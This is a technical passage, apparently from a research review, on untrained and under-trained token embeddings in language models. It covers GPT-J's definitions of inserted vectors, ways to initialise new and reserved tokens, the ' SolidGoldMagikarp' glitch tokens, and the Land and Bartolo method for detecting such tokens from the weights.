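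The mark has a limited size because attention weights cannot exceed 1. If its length is 10, it dominates the sum when added to an inserted vector of length 2, but makes up only about 1% of the sum when the vector's length is 1,000. In the second case, normalisation shrinks the whole sum to standard size, leaving the mark close to zero. The later head then fails to locate the word to define, so the model gives a generic answer.

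Watkins then found that GPT-J gives such an answer even without an inserted vector. He left the quotation marks empty, as in "A typical definition of '' would be", and set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable next token. GPT-J answered "A person who is a member of a group." Most of the other models also defined the empty string as a member or non-member of some group. A colleague with access to the base version of GPT-4 got "a person who is not a member of the clergy". Since these prompts contain only ordinary tokens, Watkins concluded in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* that normalisation could not be central.

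This conclusion goes too far. The empty string shows what GPT-J writes when the prompt contains nothing to define, which explains the content of the generic answer. It doesn't explain why a very long vector has the same effect as an empty string, and normalisation could be the reason. The two explanations are compatible, and the wording of the answers supports combining them. In the 2024 post, GPT-J defines the empty string as a member of a group of people who "share a common characteristic or trait", and it defines most of the ten words, once moved far enough out, as members of a group who "share a common characteristic or attribute".

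The default answer explains less about the region near the centroid. The two dictionary prompts produced forms of "to be" there but mostly group membership far from the centroid, so the vector cannot be equivalent to a missing word in both places. Other models also gave different definitions for the centroid and the empty string. Pythia 2.8B defined the centroid as "a thing that is not a thing" and the empty string with the sentence about the Latter-day Saints. The centroid has an ordinary length and consists of what all tokens have in common, so a model may treat it as a word of no particular kind.

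The nonsense from the larger Pythia models is also evidence against the idea that models simply default to a generic answer. After normalisation, even a huge vector has keys and values of ordinary size, so any head that attends to its position copies a random value of ordinary size. Whether the model gives a generic answer or breaks down may depend on how many heads do this. The posts report no measurements of attention and no tests that block attention to the inserted vector.

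#### Evidence from vectors with a known meaning

*Self-explaining SAE features* (2024) provides separate evidence about length. It used directions found in Google's Gemma 2B by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal vectors into simpler components. The researchers inserted each direction into a prompt that asked for the meaning of a word, and varied the vector's length. At a suitable length, the model could often explain the direction correctly. When the vector was too short, the explanations contradicted each other, and when it was too long, they became generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words". Only the length changed, so it must have caused the loss of meaning, as it did with " broccoli".

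Even when a random vector has a suitable length, the model's fluent definition may not describe it. Watkins tentatively described the themes that recur in GPT-J's definitions as a primitive ontology in its embedding space. However, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models cannot always explain their own internal vectors and often need fine-tuning to do so faithfully. GPT-J had no such fine-tuning, so its definitions are better evidence of how it completes the prompt than of what the random vectors represent.

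#### The effect of always choosing the likeliest word

One reader suggested that the low temperature made the answers look stranger than they are. If each of eight successive words has a probability of 50%, the whole phrase has a probability of only 0.4%, yet a model at temperature zero writes it every time. Many definitions could start with "A person who is not a member of the", and only a few continuations are likely after that.

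A test on the GPT-4 base model fits this account. At a temperature of 0.5, when the definition already began with a person who is not a member of "the Church", over 30% of the continuations named the Latter-day Saints and almost all the others named the Church of England. A specific definition can therefore result from a series of unremarkable choices. However, temperature does not explain every theme, because at 0.33 the same model still defined the empty string as a small round object with a hole through it.

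### Zero vectors, noise and real untrained rows

The calculations in an earlier section suggested that a near-zero row should act roughly like a missing word, while a noise row should add arbitrary content. Watkins reports a small test in which GPT-J, given a vector of exact zeros, produced the definition "a person who is a member of a group", the same as for the empty string. With random vectors of length 0.05, the definitions varied.

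Normalisation can explain the sudden change. With the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵, the first layer enlarges a vector of length 0.05 to about 24% of full size, enough for its random direction to have a strong influence. A row of length 10⁻¹² would remain practically zero. If GPT-J is typical, a model whose unused rows have decayed to almost nothing should define those tokens with its default answer, while a model whose unused rows are still full-length noise should give each token a different, arbitrary definition.

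These results come from one model, and all the prompts in these posts ask for a definition, which a model can produce even for a word it hasn't learned. One reader suggested using the vector as a name or a verb in a short story instead, but the posts report no such test.

Most of the sampled vectors also differ from a row still at its starting values. Watkins built them around the centroid, so those at ordinary distances from it share a large component with every real token. A row of pure starting noise would lack this component. With a length of 1.28, as in the earlier example, it would lie about 2.1 from GPT-J's centroid. None of the 50,257 tokens lies more than about 1.3 away, and many of GPT-J's glitch tokens are unusually close to the centroid, so the glitch tokens' rows can't be untouched noise of this kind.

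Watkins also asked GPT-3 to define several glitch tokens, and the answers resembled those for random vectors. The model defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture" and "inventoryQuantity" as a small, usually round ornament. He had no access to GPT-3's embedding rows or to the tokens' training history, so the resemblance could come from poorly trained rows or from the model's usual response to a word it cannot identify.

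## New and reserved tokens used before they are trained

Developers sometimes add tokens to a finished model, for example for common words in another language, or start using a reserved token as a marker in conversations. Until further training updates the token's embedding, the token acts as an input much like the vectors Watkins inserted into GPT-J. As an output, an added token can behave very differently from a token that was in the vocabulary during training but absent from the data. Training pushed down the absent token's logit but not the added token's, and in some models the added token receives almost all the probability.

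### How a new token can take over the output

Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, added the names Aragorn, Frodo and Lothlorien to GPT-2 as single tokens. At the time, Hugging Face's software filled new embedding rows with small random numbers. Given the prompt "Dogs are great because they are", which contains none of the new tokens, GPT-2 continued with "Aragorn Aragorn Aragorn Aragorn Frodo Aragorn".

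The softmax explains this. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of all the existing logits. A new token with output row u adds exp(u·h) to that sum, so the probability of every existing token is multiplied by

Z / (Z + exp(u·h)).

If u is zero, the new token's logit is 0 and its exponential is 1. A small random row gives nearly the same result. With a standard deviation of 0.02 and a final vector h of length 100, the new token's logit is typically within about 2 of zero. The effect on the other tokens depends on Z, which is far below 1 if all the existing logits are strongly negative.

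Suppose a model has three tokens with logits of −20, −21 and −23. Their exponentials add up to 2.9 × 10⁻⁹, and their probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. A fourth token with a logit of 0 adds 1 to the sum and gets 99.9999997% of the probability. If the first three logits were 0, −1 and −3 instead, their probabilities before the fourth token was added would be the same, but the fourth token would get only 41%. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with logits around zero, a new token with a logit of 0 would get almost none of the probability.

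Training therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, and Hewitt's best guess is that strongly negative logits arise by accident during optimisation. One cause might be that all output rows can drift together under Adam.

To see how often this happens, Hewitt calculated the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals log(1 + exp(u·h)/Z). For GPT-2 small with a zero row, it was close to 0 after some passages of Wikipedia text but between 60 and 70 after many others. These values are too low because Hewitt added 10⁻³⁰ to Z to avoid numerical errors, which caps the result at 69. The existing logits at those positions must all have been around −69 or lower. In GPT-2 large, the divergence was near zero everywhere, and the model didn't get stuck on new tokens. Hewitt expects most language models to be like GPT-2 large in this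 respect.

### Starting from the average row

Hewitt's remedy is to set the new row to the average of the existing ones, u = (u₁ + … + u_n)/n. The new token's logit is then the average of the existing logits. The exponential curve bends upward, so the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality):

exp(u·h) ≤ (exp(u₁·h) + … + exp(u_n·h)) / n = Z/n.

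Putting Z/n into the formula for the divergence gives

log(1 + exp(u·h)/Z) ≤ log(1 + 1/n).

Z cancels out, so the new token's probability is at most 1/(n + 1), however negative the logits are. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, this limit is about 0.00002. In the example with three tokens, the limit is 25%, and the new token has a logit of −21.3 and a probability of 15.7%.

The limit applies only until a new token appears in the input, because the model's response to that token's vector is unpredictable. It doesn't strictly hold if the developer adds random noise to the average. The limit grows with the number of new tokens, and for k of them the same derivation gives log(1 + k/n).

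A low starting probability doesn't slow learning, because when the new token is the correct answer, the gradient for its output row is (p − 1)h, which is almost full length when p is close to zero. Hewitt added 100 words that are common in Wikipedia text but that GPT-2's tokenizer splits, then fine-tuned four models on that text for 500 steps. GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and a 125-million-parameter model from EleutherAI learned faster when the new rows started as the average row plus a little noise than when they started as zeros or small random values, because the first steps weren't used to lower the new tokens' probabilities. In GPT-2 large, the starting values made no difference.

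*Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's resizing function now follows this advice by default. The function draws each new row from a normal distribution centered on the average of the existing rows, with their covariance multiplied by a small factor such as 10⁻⁵. At that factor, the new rows are spread about 0.3% as widely as the existing ones. PyTorch's equivalent, *resize_token_embeddings*, sets every new row to the exact average.

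Starting new tokens at the average embedding protects the output distribution but gives the model no information about those tokens when they appear in the input. When given vectors this close to the centroid as "words" to define, GPT-J defined almost all of them as a person who is not a member of a group. The new tokens also start with nearly the same vector, so they are as hard to tell apart as the collapsed unused tokens in small transformers. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) adds Amharic and Tigrinya tokens this way and relies on further training to separate them. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) considers both common methods, average and random initialization, unsuitable for codes that stand for products or other items. Average rows erase the differences between the codes, while random rows keep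 them distinct but have no connection to language.

### Llama 3's reserved tokens

Meta released Llama 3 as a base model, which continues text, and an Instruct model, which is trained for conversation. The conversation format puts a pair of header markers around each speaker's name and an end-of-turn marker after each message. Both models have these markers in their vocabulary, but PyTorch's documentation describes the markers as untrained in the base model and recommends not using the format when running that model without fine-tuning.

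Many people fine-tune the base model on conversations, and the conversation format puts untrained tokens into every example. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2024, Han warned that this could produce NaN gradients, which stop the model from learning. His list of untrained tokens included the three markers and the reserved special tokens numbered 0 to 250. According to AI Engineer's written summary, a graph in the talk plotted the average value of each token's embedding, and some were zero.

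Others published repaired copies. David Xue of the company Astronomer adjusted the input and output rows in a copy that Featherless' *Llama-3-8B-Special-Tokens-Adjusted* (2024) dates to 22 April 2024. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* replaced the three markers' zero rows with the average of the ordinary tokens' rows. For *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds*, chargoddard copied the rows from the Instruct version and reported "less glossolalia" when a marker appeared in the input. This fits the idea that several untrained tokens in one prompt can make the output incoherent, though the description gives no examples or counts.

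The accounts differ on what the original rows contained. chargoddard describes them as random, while Han's graph and the second repaired copy indicate zeros. Llama 3 8B has untied embeddings, so long training with weight decay could have shrunk unused input rows to nearly zero. Weight decay would not explain zeros in the output rows, because those rows receive a gradient at every step.

A zero row doesn't break the forward calculation, but it enlarges the gradient, because the normalisation layer divides the gradient by the same number as the vector. With ε = 10⁻⁵, this multiplies the gradient by 316 for a zero row, compared with about 50 for a row of noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. This would not normally cause NaN by itself, but it could contribute in a 16-bit number format with a maximum of 65,504, where larger values become infinite. None of these reports traces the NaN gradients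 to a particular step or records how often they occurred, so they are good evidence that the tokens were untrained but weaker evidence about the cause of the failures.

### Adapters that leave the new rows frozen

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people train a small adapter instead. In LoRA, a popular method, the original weights stay frozen, and training updates two small matrices whose product is added to a larger one. According to the *LoRA* page in the documentation for PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, the default settings adapt only the query and value matrices in the attention blocks. The embedding matrix therefore stays frozen, and a new token's row keeps its starting value however often the token appears in the training text.

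This mistake is easy to make because training otherwise proceeds normally. In the forum thread *Special tokens & Embeddings requries grad?*, a user describes fine-tuning a compressed version of Gemma 2B with LoRA and several new special tokens. After many steps, the new embeddings had not changed, and the model never generated the new tokens. A reply suggests adding the embedding and output matrices to the list of matrices the adapter trains.

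Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* page gives the same instruction. It also says to save the embedding layer with the adapter, and to resize the base model in the same way before reloading the adapter. The page warns that if a randomly initialised classification layer isn't saved, the software creates a different random one the next time the model is loaded. New embedding rows drawn at random would have the same problem if they weren't saved, because the adapter would have been trained with one set of vectors and then used with another.

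PEFT can also train only the embedding rows a user selects. For Gemma 2 2B, Hugging Face's *Trainable Tokens* estimates that this saves about 4 GiB of memory compared with training the whole embedding matrix. The user still has to add the tokens to the tokenizer and enlarge the matrix. In an untied model, a plain list of token IDs selects only the input rows, so the user has to name the output matrix separately to train its rows.

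An example in the LoRA documentation adds markers for the start and end of a model's thinking to Mistral 7B, but lists only the input embedding matrix for training. Mistral 7B has untied embeddings, so its output matrix is separate. If that matrix stays frozen and a marker's output row is the exact average of the others, the marker's logit is always the average of the other logits and can't exceed the highest of them. A model that always picks the token with the highest logit will then never write the marker, whatever the adapter learns. This doesn't matter for a token that appears only in the input, but the model has to write the end marker itself.

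*Low-Rank Embedding Adaptation for Models with Expanding Vocabularies* found that training the whole embedding matrix, both old and new rows, makes the model worse at predicting old tokens within one or two passes through the data, while the new rows are still improving.

### How much the starting values matter

Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, measured how much worse a model performs when a word it used to read as several tokens is replaced by a single new one. They added words that are frequent in medical tests as new tokens to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without training the layers. The models then answered the tests and wrote definitions of the new tokens, and Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the definitions were correct. The table gives the averages.

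| Input row of the new token | Score on medical tests | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| No new token, word in its original pieces | 66.5 | 95.8% |
| Random | 57.5 | 0.1% |
| Average of the rows of the word's pieces | 60.8 | 18.6% |
| Next-token training of the new rows only | 63.0 | 59.4% |
| Distillation | 64.6 | 74.4% |
| Distillation with some next-token training | 64.7 | 83.3% |

The random rows had the same mean and spread as the existing ones, so they are more like the vectors Watkins placed at an ordinary distance from GPT-J's centroid than like initialisation noise. They lowered the models' test scores by only 9 points but made correct definitions practically impossible. The other words in a medical question help with the answer, but a request to define the token contains nothing else that identifies the word.

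The method in the third row of the table averages the embeddings of the word's own pieces, while Hewitt's averages those of the whole vocabulary. Averaging the pieces preserves some of the word's meaning, but Dobler and colleagues argue that much of that meaning isn't in the pieces' embeddings. For example, "palatable" may be split into " pal", "at" and "able", none of which is about taste. The model's layers build the meaning from the sequence of pieces, and an average also loses their order.

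Their distillation method extracts the word's meaning from the model's layers. The model first reads a short text with the word split into its original pieces, and the program records the final hidden vectors at the positions after the word. The model then reads the same text with the single new token in place of those pieces. The program adjusts only the new token's embedding row to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of vectors. Processing 2,500 new tokens this way took less than ten minutes on one GPU, with up to 25 texts of 50 tokens for each word.

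Distillation also worked for whole phrases, such as "spill the beans". The models correctly defined 64.6% of the new phrase tokens with distilled embeddings, 6.7% with the average of the pieces' embeddings, and none with random embeddings. When the phrases were left as their original pieces, the models were right 90% of the time.

The method failed in one of the eight models, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote no correct definitions. Its embeddings are tied, so each distilled row also served as an output row. Distillation doesn't limit a row's length, and one new row became so long that its logit was too high and the model generated that token all the time. Hewitt saw the same symptom in GPT-2, but there the token's logit was near zero and the others were strongly negative. Adding some ordinary next-token training kept the rows shorter and raised the share of correct definitions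 to 79.5%.

For untied models, Dobler and colleagues suggest leaving out the new output rows or setting them to zero if no other method supplies them. Hewitt's results suggest checking how high or low the model's logits usually are before setting the rows to zero.

Dobler and colleagues also tried updating all the embeddings on the short texts. The average medical score was 59.8, lower than when each new token's embedding was the average of its pieces' embeddings, with no training. The score was lower because the updates made the old tokens' embeddings worse. The texts were selected to contain the new words, so a more typical mixture would probably do less damage.

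#### After further training

Further training makes up for much of a poor initialization. Dobler and colleagues added 1,000 Arabic tokens to Mistral 7B, which shortened Arabic test questions by 36%. The model scored 47.4 with the original tokenization. With the new tokens, it initially scored 36.2 when each new embedding was the average of the embeddings of its pieces, and 44.2 when the new embeddings were learned by distillation. Moderate training of the embeddings and the first and last layers raised these scores to 45.4 and 47.5, narrowing the gap between the two methods from 8 points to about 2.

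Joshi and colleagues compared over 20 sets of starting values at a larger scale. They added 25,600 Hindi tokens to Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, which already had 131,072 tokens. This reduced the average length of a Hindi word from 1.95 to 1.25 tokens. If every new row had been the exact average of the existing rows, the new tokens together could have received at most 16% of the probability before training, according to the formula for several new tokens.

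Methods that average the rows of a token's pieces did best. The best version weighted the pieces equally for the input row and by their number of characters for the output row. It also scaled the input row up to the typical length of a Hindi row. Averaging tends to shorten vectors. For example, the average of two perpendicular rows of length 1 has length 0.71. This version reached the same loss as Hugging Face's default in less than a sixth of the training steps. On MILU-Hindi, a set of test questions in Hindi, it was more accurate after 500 steps than the default was after 3,500.

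The loss before training poorly predicted which method would do best, but a 50-step trial run predicted it reliably. Hewitt's limit therefore keeps new tokens from disrupting the model at the start, but it doesn't identify which rows will let the model learn fastest.

Some released models already initialize a new token's row by averaging the rows of its pieces. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes doing this separately for the input and output matrices. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) is more cautious about averaging the rows of related words, because this relies on the geometry of a model's embeddings encoding meaning, and the extent to which it does varies a lot between models. A reserved marker has no useful pieces to average, so its developer has to choose a different starting point or copy the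 row of a token with a similar function.

### Reserved tokens as made-up words

Some researchers use a reserved token to study how a model learns a new word. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3 8B groups of five sentences that all used the same word, such as "ski", and replaced the word with a reserved token. The model had to predict each sentence from the ones before it. The next group used the same token for a different word, so the token's embedding row could not store the meaning of any one word.

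All the layers stayed frozen, and training changed only the input and output rows of two reserved tokens, the placeholder and a separator between sentences. The model still got better at telling new words apart, identifying their part of speech, and writing new sentences and definitions for them. Earlier experiments with small transformers suggested that random vectors cause trouble mainly because the layers haven't learned to use them. Here, training instead adjusted the placeholder's vector so that the existing layers could use it as "a word to work out from context".

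The baseline used made-up words such as "dax", typed as ordinary text, so the comparison doesn't measure how Llama handles a reserved token before training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may infer a meaning from such a word's spelling. On a test with four candidate words, where chance accuracy is 25%, the baseline matched new words to sentences with 71% accuracy on speech addressed to children and 78% on a broader collection of text. Small models trained from scratch with the placeholder method reached 72% and 77%, after training on far less text.

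A reserved or added token can also acquire one lasting meaning while the rest of the model stays frozen. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes training the embedding of an invented word to stand for a concept that people or models lack a word for. It notes that the model's output is unchanged when the prompt doesn't contain the invented word. This holds only if the new word has no output row, because by Hewitt's formula any added output row takes at least a little probability from the existing tokens.

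## Untrained tokens in released models

The best-known glitch tokens were discovered by chance in January 2023. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, by Rumbelow and Watkins, describes how they sorted the embedding rows of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters and found the same few odd strings near the middle of many of them. GPT-3, which has the same vocabulary, usually failed to repeat these strings when asked. Other researchers have since searched whole vocabularies for such tokens and reported shares ranging from a few hundredths of a percent to almost a fifth of the vocabulary. These shares vary partly because the models differ, but mostly because the researchers used different tests.

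### How clustering exposed " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins used k-means clustering, which divides vectors into groups and computes the average of each. They looked up the tokens closest to each average to see what the group had in common. Most groups had a recognisable theme, but the closest tokens often included strings unrelated to it, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan".

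In GPT-2 small and GPT-J, these strings were among the tokens closest to the centroid of the vocabulary. A typical GPT-J embedding is at a distance of about 1 from the centroid and 1.42 from any other typical embedding, so an embedding at the centroid is closer to each token than most other tokens are. A reader, justin_dan, pointed out that statisticians call this effect hubness.

The researchers then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. They set aside the tokens it repeated correctly and gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50. This left 374 tokens. They classed 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused", but admit the definition is fuzzy.

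The merely confused tokens are mostly ends of words, such as "bsite" and "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "website" and "sovereignty". Lack of training is an unlikely cause. If the tokenizer splits "sovereignty" before "ignty", the model gets plenty of training on "ignty" because the token occurs whenever the word does. But the token always follows the same beginning, so the model is never trained to write it alone.

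### What GPT-3 and ChatGPT answered

Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat the strings, using twelve versions of the request and a temperature of zero. Some answers evaded the request, such as "I can't hear you" or a refusal on security grounds. Others replaced the string with something unrelated. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". GPT-3 also spelled out words that don't exist, such as N-E-S-T-A-R-D for "oreAndOnline", and answered a few requests with insults, including "You're a jerk" for "StreamerBot".

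The same prompt sometimes produced different answers even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable token. The researchers guessed that several tokens had almost equal logits, so tiny rounding errors could change which one ranked first.

About 15% of GPT-3's answers contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the model can repeat without difficulty. GPT-2 and GPT-J didn't show this preference when given the same strings, so the cause must lie in GPT-3 rather than in the strings.

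The word that models substituted for " SolidGoldMagikarp" was stable enough to help identify them. According to the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), OpenAI's ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute", while the older text-davinci-002 answered "disperse". When a reader of Rumbelow and Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with the token, the list began with "disperse", "allocate" and "circulate". Since two different prompts led to the same meaning, the answer probably depends on the token's vector rather than being a default for unreadable words. An untrained vector could have this effect if it happened to match features that the layers use for "distribute".

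The same reader's results suggest that some glitch tokens received enough training for the model to learn something about them. For "gmaxwell", the username of someone involved with Bitcoin, the model listed "cryptocurrency", "blockchain" and "Bitcoin".

Other striking answers came from the wording around the tokens. The reader described a list of glitch tokens as a coded language and asked text-davinci-003 for a sentence in it, and the model wrote about a powerful being that could distribute its code across the universe. When the reader removed the tokens and kept the rest of the prompt, the model still wrote about a sentient being striving to reach its highest potential.

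#### Repetition after three examples

GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so a failure to repeat a string on request is weak evidence about their embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore gave them prompts containing three strings, each followed by an exact copy, and then a fourth string for the model to copy. They tested 85 glitch tokens, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

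| Model | Glitch tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings were presumably as new to the models as any glitch token, but the tokenizer splits them into short, familiar pieces. GPT-J copied all of them but only a fifth of the glitch tokens. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't cause the failure, which must come from the single token that stands for the glitch string.

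One reader suggested that GPT-J did worse than GPT-2 XL because its embeddings are untied, so nothing built in links a token's input row to its output row. GPT-2 small has tied embeddings and did no better than GPT-J, though it also failed on 18% of ordinary words. The three models also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tying.

### The dispute over tied embeddings

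Readers also disagreed about how much GPT-2's embeddings could show about GPT-3. One argued that the rows in GPT-2 got their odd positions from the output gradient, which moves the input rows of tokens absent from the training data only in a tied model. If GPT-3 was untied, as this reader believed, the gradient would not have moved its rows for these tokens, and the clustering results wouldn't apply. Nobody outside OpenAI could check, because the company had not published GPT-3's rows. Another reader noted that GPT-J could serve as a substitute, because it has GPT-2's vocabulary and untied embeddings.

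Rumbelow and Watkins measured distances from the centroid in all three models for which they had the rows.

| Model | Embeddings | Average distance of all tokens | Distance of the main group of glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Tied | 3.39 | About 1.53, among the closest |
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 1.84 | About 3.33, among the farthest |
| GPT-J | Untied | 1.00 | About 0.063, among the closest |

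Glitch tokens gather near the centroid in GPT-J, whose input and output embeddings are untied, so tying can't be the only cause. In the tied models, the shared output gradient explains why these tokens would move together. Their final position relative to the centroid also depends on where training moves all the other rows, which may be why the two GPT-2 models give opposite results.

Distance from the centroid is a poor general test for under-trained tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the tokens closest to the centroid are common ones such as " It" and "'re". Even in GPT-2 small, the farthest tokens include "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", which look like fragments of code from online shops.

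### Whether GPT-J's rows ever moved

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that most glitch tokens' rows might still be close to their starting values. This would be expected in an untied model such as GPT-J, where tokens absent from the training data have zero input gradient. But ordinary starting noise doesn't fit the measured positions. A random row centred on zero would be at least about 1.7 from GPT-J's centroid, while the glitch tokens' rows are only about 0.063 away. These rows must all point in almost exactly the centroid's direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. Independent noise would not align thousands of numbers like this, so something must have added the same large vector to every row.

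#### A shared offset in the code

GPT-J's original code offers a likely explanation. Xiao, in *Should gpt-j-6B model's embedding layer have bias?*, observes that this code builds the embedding as a linear layer from the software library Haiku, which adds a learned bias vector by default. The vector for token k is then

x_k = w_k + b,

where w_k belongs to that token alone and b is the same for all tokens. An early prototype points the same way. kingoflolz (2021), in *jax-sharded-transformer*, the owner of GPT-J's code repository, used the same type of layer and left the bias switched on. The prototype is not the code that trained GPT-J, but it supports Xiao's description.

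Every token in the training text contributes to the gradient of b, so training can move b a long way. If token k never appears in that text, w_k receives no gradient, but the complete vector x_k still changes because b does. This happens even though the model has learned nothing about token k.

Hugging Face's version of GPT-J stores one row per token and no separate bias. Xiao asked whether this was a conversion mistake. It may not be, since adding b to every row beforehand gives the model the same input. The released rows suggest that the converter did add b, because without it an absent token's row would be only the small random vector w_k and would lie at least 1.7 from the centroid.

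When every row includes b, b cancels out of the distance from the centroid, leaving the distance between w_k and the average of all the w vectors. A distance of 0.063 then corresponds to random entries of about 0.001 (0.063/√4,096 ≈ 0.00098), a twentieth of the conventional starting size of 0.02. GPT-J may have started from smaller numbers, or weight decay may have shrunk the entries. At the rates in the earlier worked example, about 200,000 steps of decay would be enough.

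#### A comparison with impossible bytes

Ten of the nineteen tokens closest to GPT-J's centroid make a useful reference group because, in GPT-2's numbering, they stand for bytes that can't occur in valid UTF-8 text. Their IDs are among 124, 125 and 177 to 187, which represent the bytes C0, C1 and F5 to FF. Their distances from the centroid run from 0.0626 to 0.0635. " SolidGoldMagikarp" falls within this range, at 0.0628.

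By this measure, " SolidGoldMagikarp" can't be told apart from tokens that almost certainly never occurred. At a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, a single occurrence would have moved each entry by a total of about 0.0009, and the whole row by 0.06, by the Adam calculation in an earlier section. That would have increased the distance from 0.063 to about 0.085. A few occurrences remain possible, because weight decay could have erased the effect of an early one, and a late one would have moved the row less if the learning rate had fallen by then, as it usually does.

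The 143 surplus rows in GPT-J's matrix would be an even better reference, but Rumbelow and Watkins removed them from their lists.

The rows' position also explains why, in *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random*, most of the glitch tokens never had the highest dot product with a random direction. Along a random direction, an ordinary GPT-J row typically differs from the centroid by about 0.016, and the largest of 50,000 such differences is around 0.07. For a row only 0.063 from the centroid, the typical difference is 0.001, so it will practically never have the highest dot product, whether or not it is strictly inside the convex hull.

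### Detecting under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo developed a detection method that works on any model with public weights. It ranks tokens by an indicator calculated from the embeddings, then tests the most suspicious ones with prompts. The ranking takes little computation and leaves only a small part of the vocabulary to run through the model.

#### The two indicators

For models with untied embeddings, the indicator of an untrained token is the length of its input embedding, |e_k|, which weight decay can bring close to zero if the token is absent from the training data. The method needs no examples of untrained tokens, but it depends on how the developers initialised the embeddings and applied weight decay to them.

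For tied models, the indicator uses the shared movement of absent tokens' output rows. The user first chooses m reference tokens that are almost certainly untrained, such as reserved placeholders, impossible bytes or surplus rows, and averages their output rows:

u_ref = (u₁ + … + u_m) / m.

Every token then gets a cosine distance from that average:

C_k = 1 − (u_k·u_ref) / (|u_k||u_ref|).

A distance near 0 means the token's row points in nearly the same direction as the untrained rows. Suppose two reference rows are (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), with an average of (−3, 0). A token with the row (−2, 0.5) is suspect because its distance from this average is 0.03. A token with the row (1, 2) has a distance of 1.45, so it is not suspect. Averaging several reference tokens keeps their shared direction and cancels much of the random difference between them.

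A direction shared by every row in the vocabulary could make it harder to tell untrained tokens from trained ones, so Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average of all rows and, separately, removing the direction in which the rows vary most. Neither change helped consistently. In Gemma 2B, subtracting the average raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 with the simple indicator to 3,310, while removing the direction lowered it to 2,889. In GPT-2 Medium, the number was 49 with all three methods.

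#### The prompt test

Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of tokens ranked most suspicious. They left out tokens that contain only part of a character, which are hard to put in a written prompt, and tokens that the tokenizer never produces. They identified this second group by converting each token to text and back and checking whether the same ID returned.

The test uses three prompts. The first describes a device that copies its input exactly and shows many identical trials with the token. The second gives an example in which an assistant repeats a meaningless word before saying that it doesn't know the word, then asks what the token means. The third repeats the token several times in a row and lets the model continue.

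For each prompt, the model generates three tokens at temperature zero, and the program records the tested token's probability at each position. The token counts as confirmed if the highest of these nine probabilities is below 1%. A single 2% probability after many repetitions is therefore enough to clear it. Using different prompts reduces false alarms, for instance when a model would write the same word without its leading space.

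Land and Bartolo also tested almost every token in OLMo v1.7 7B and found 191 failures. Testing only the top-ranked candidates caught 175 of them with a fiftieth of the prompts. About 18% of these candidates failed, versus 0.03% of the remaining tokens. The choice of indicator made little difference, as the versions based on output rows yielded 177 to 179 confirmed tokens.

The ranking closely matched OLMo's training counts for every indicator, across ten orders of magnitude of frequency. This is the best evidence that the method detects a lack of training and not just strange behaviour, although it comes from one model.

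### What the search found

The table shows some of the models that Land and Bartolo tested. The last column is the number of confirmed tokens divided by the vocabulary size.

| Model | Vocabulary | Embeddings | Confirmed among tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | Tied | 67 of 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | 50,400 | Untied | 200 of 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | Untied | 10 of 993 | 0.02% |
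| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | Untied | 175 of 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | Untied | 20 of 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | Untied | 556 of 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Command R | 255,029 | Tied | 306 of 5,012 | 0.12% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | Tied | 75 of 5,012 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | Tied | 3,161 of 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | Tied | 800 of 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | Untied | 2,450 of 2,966 | 1.62% |

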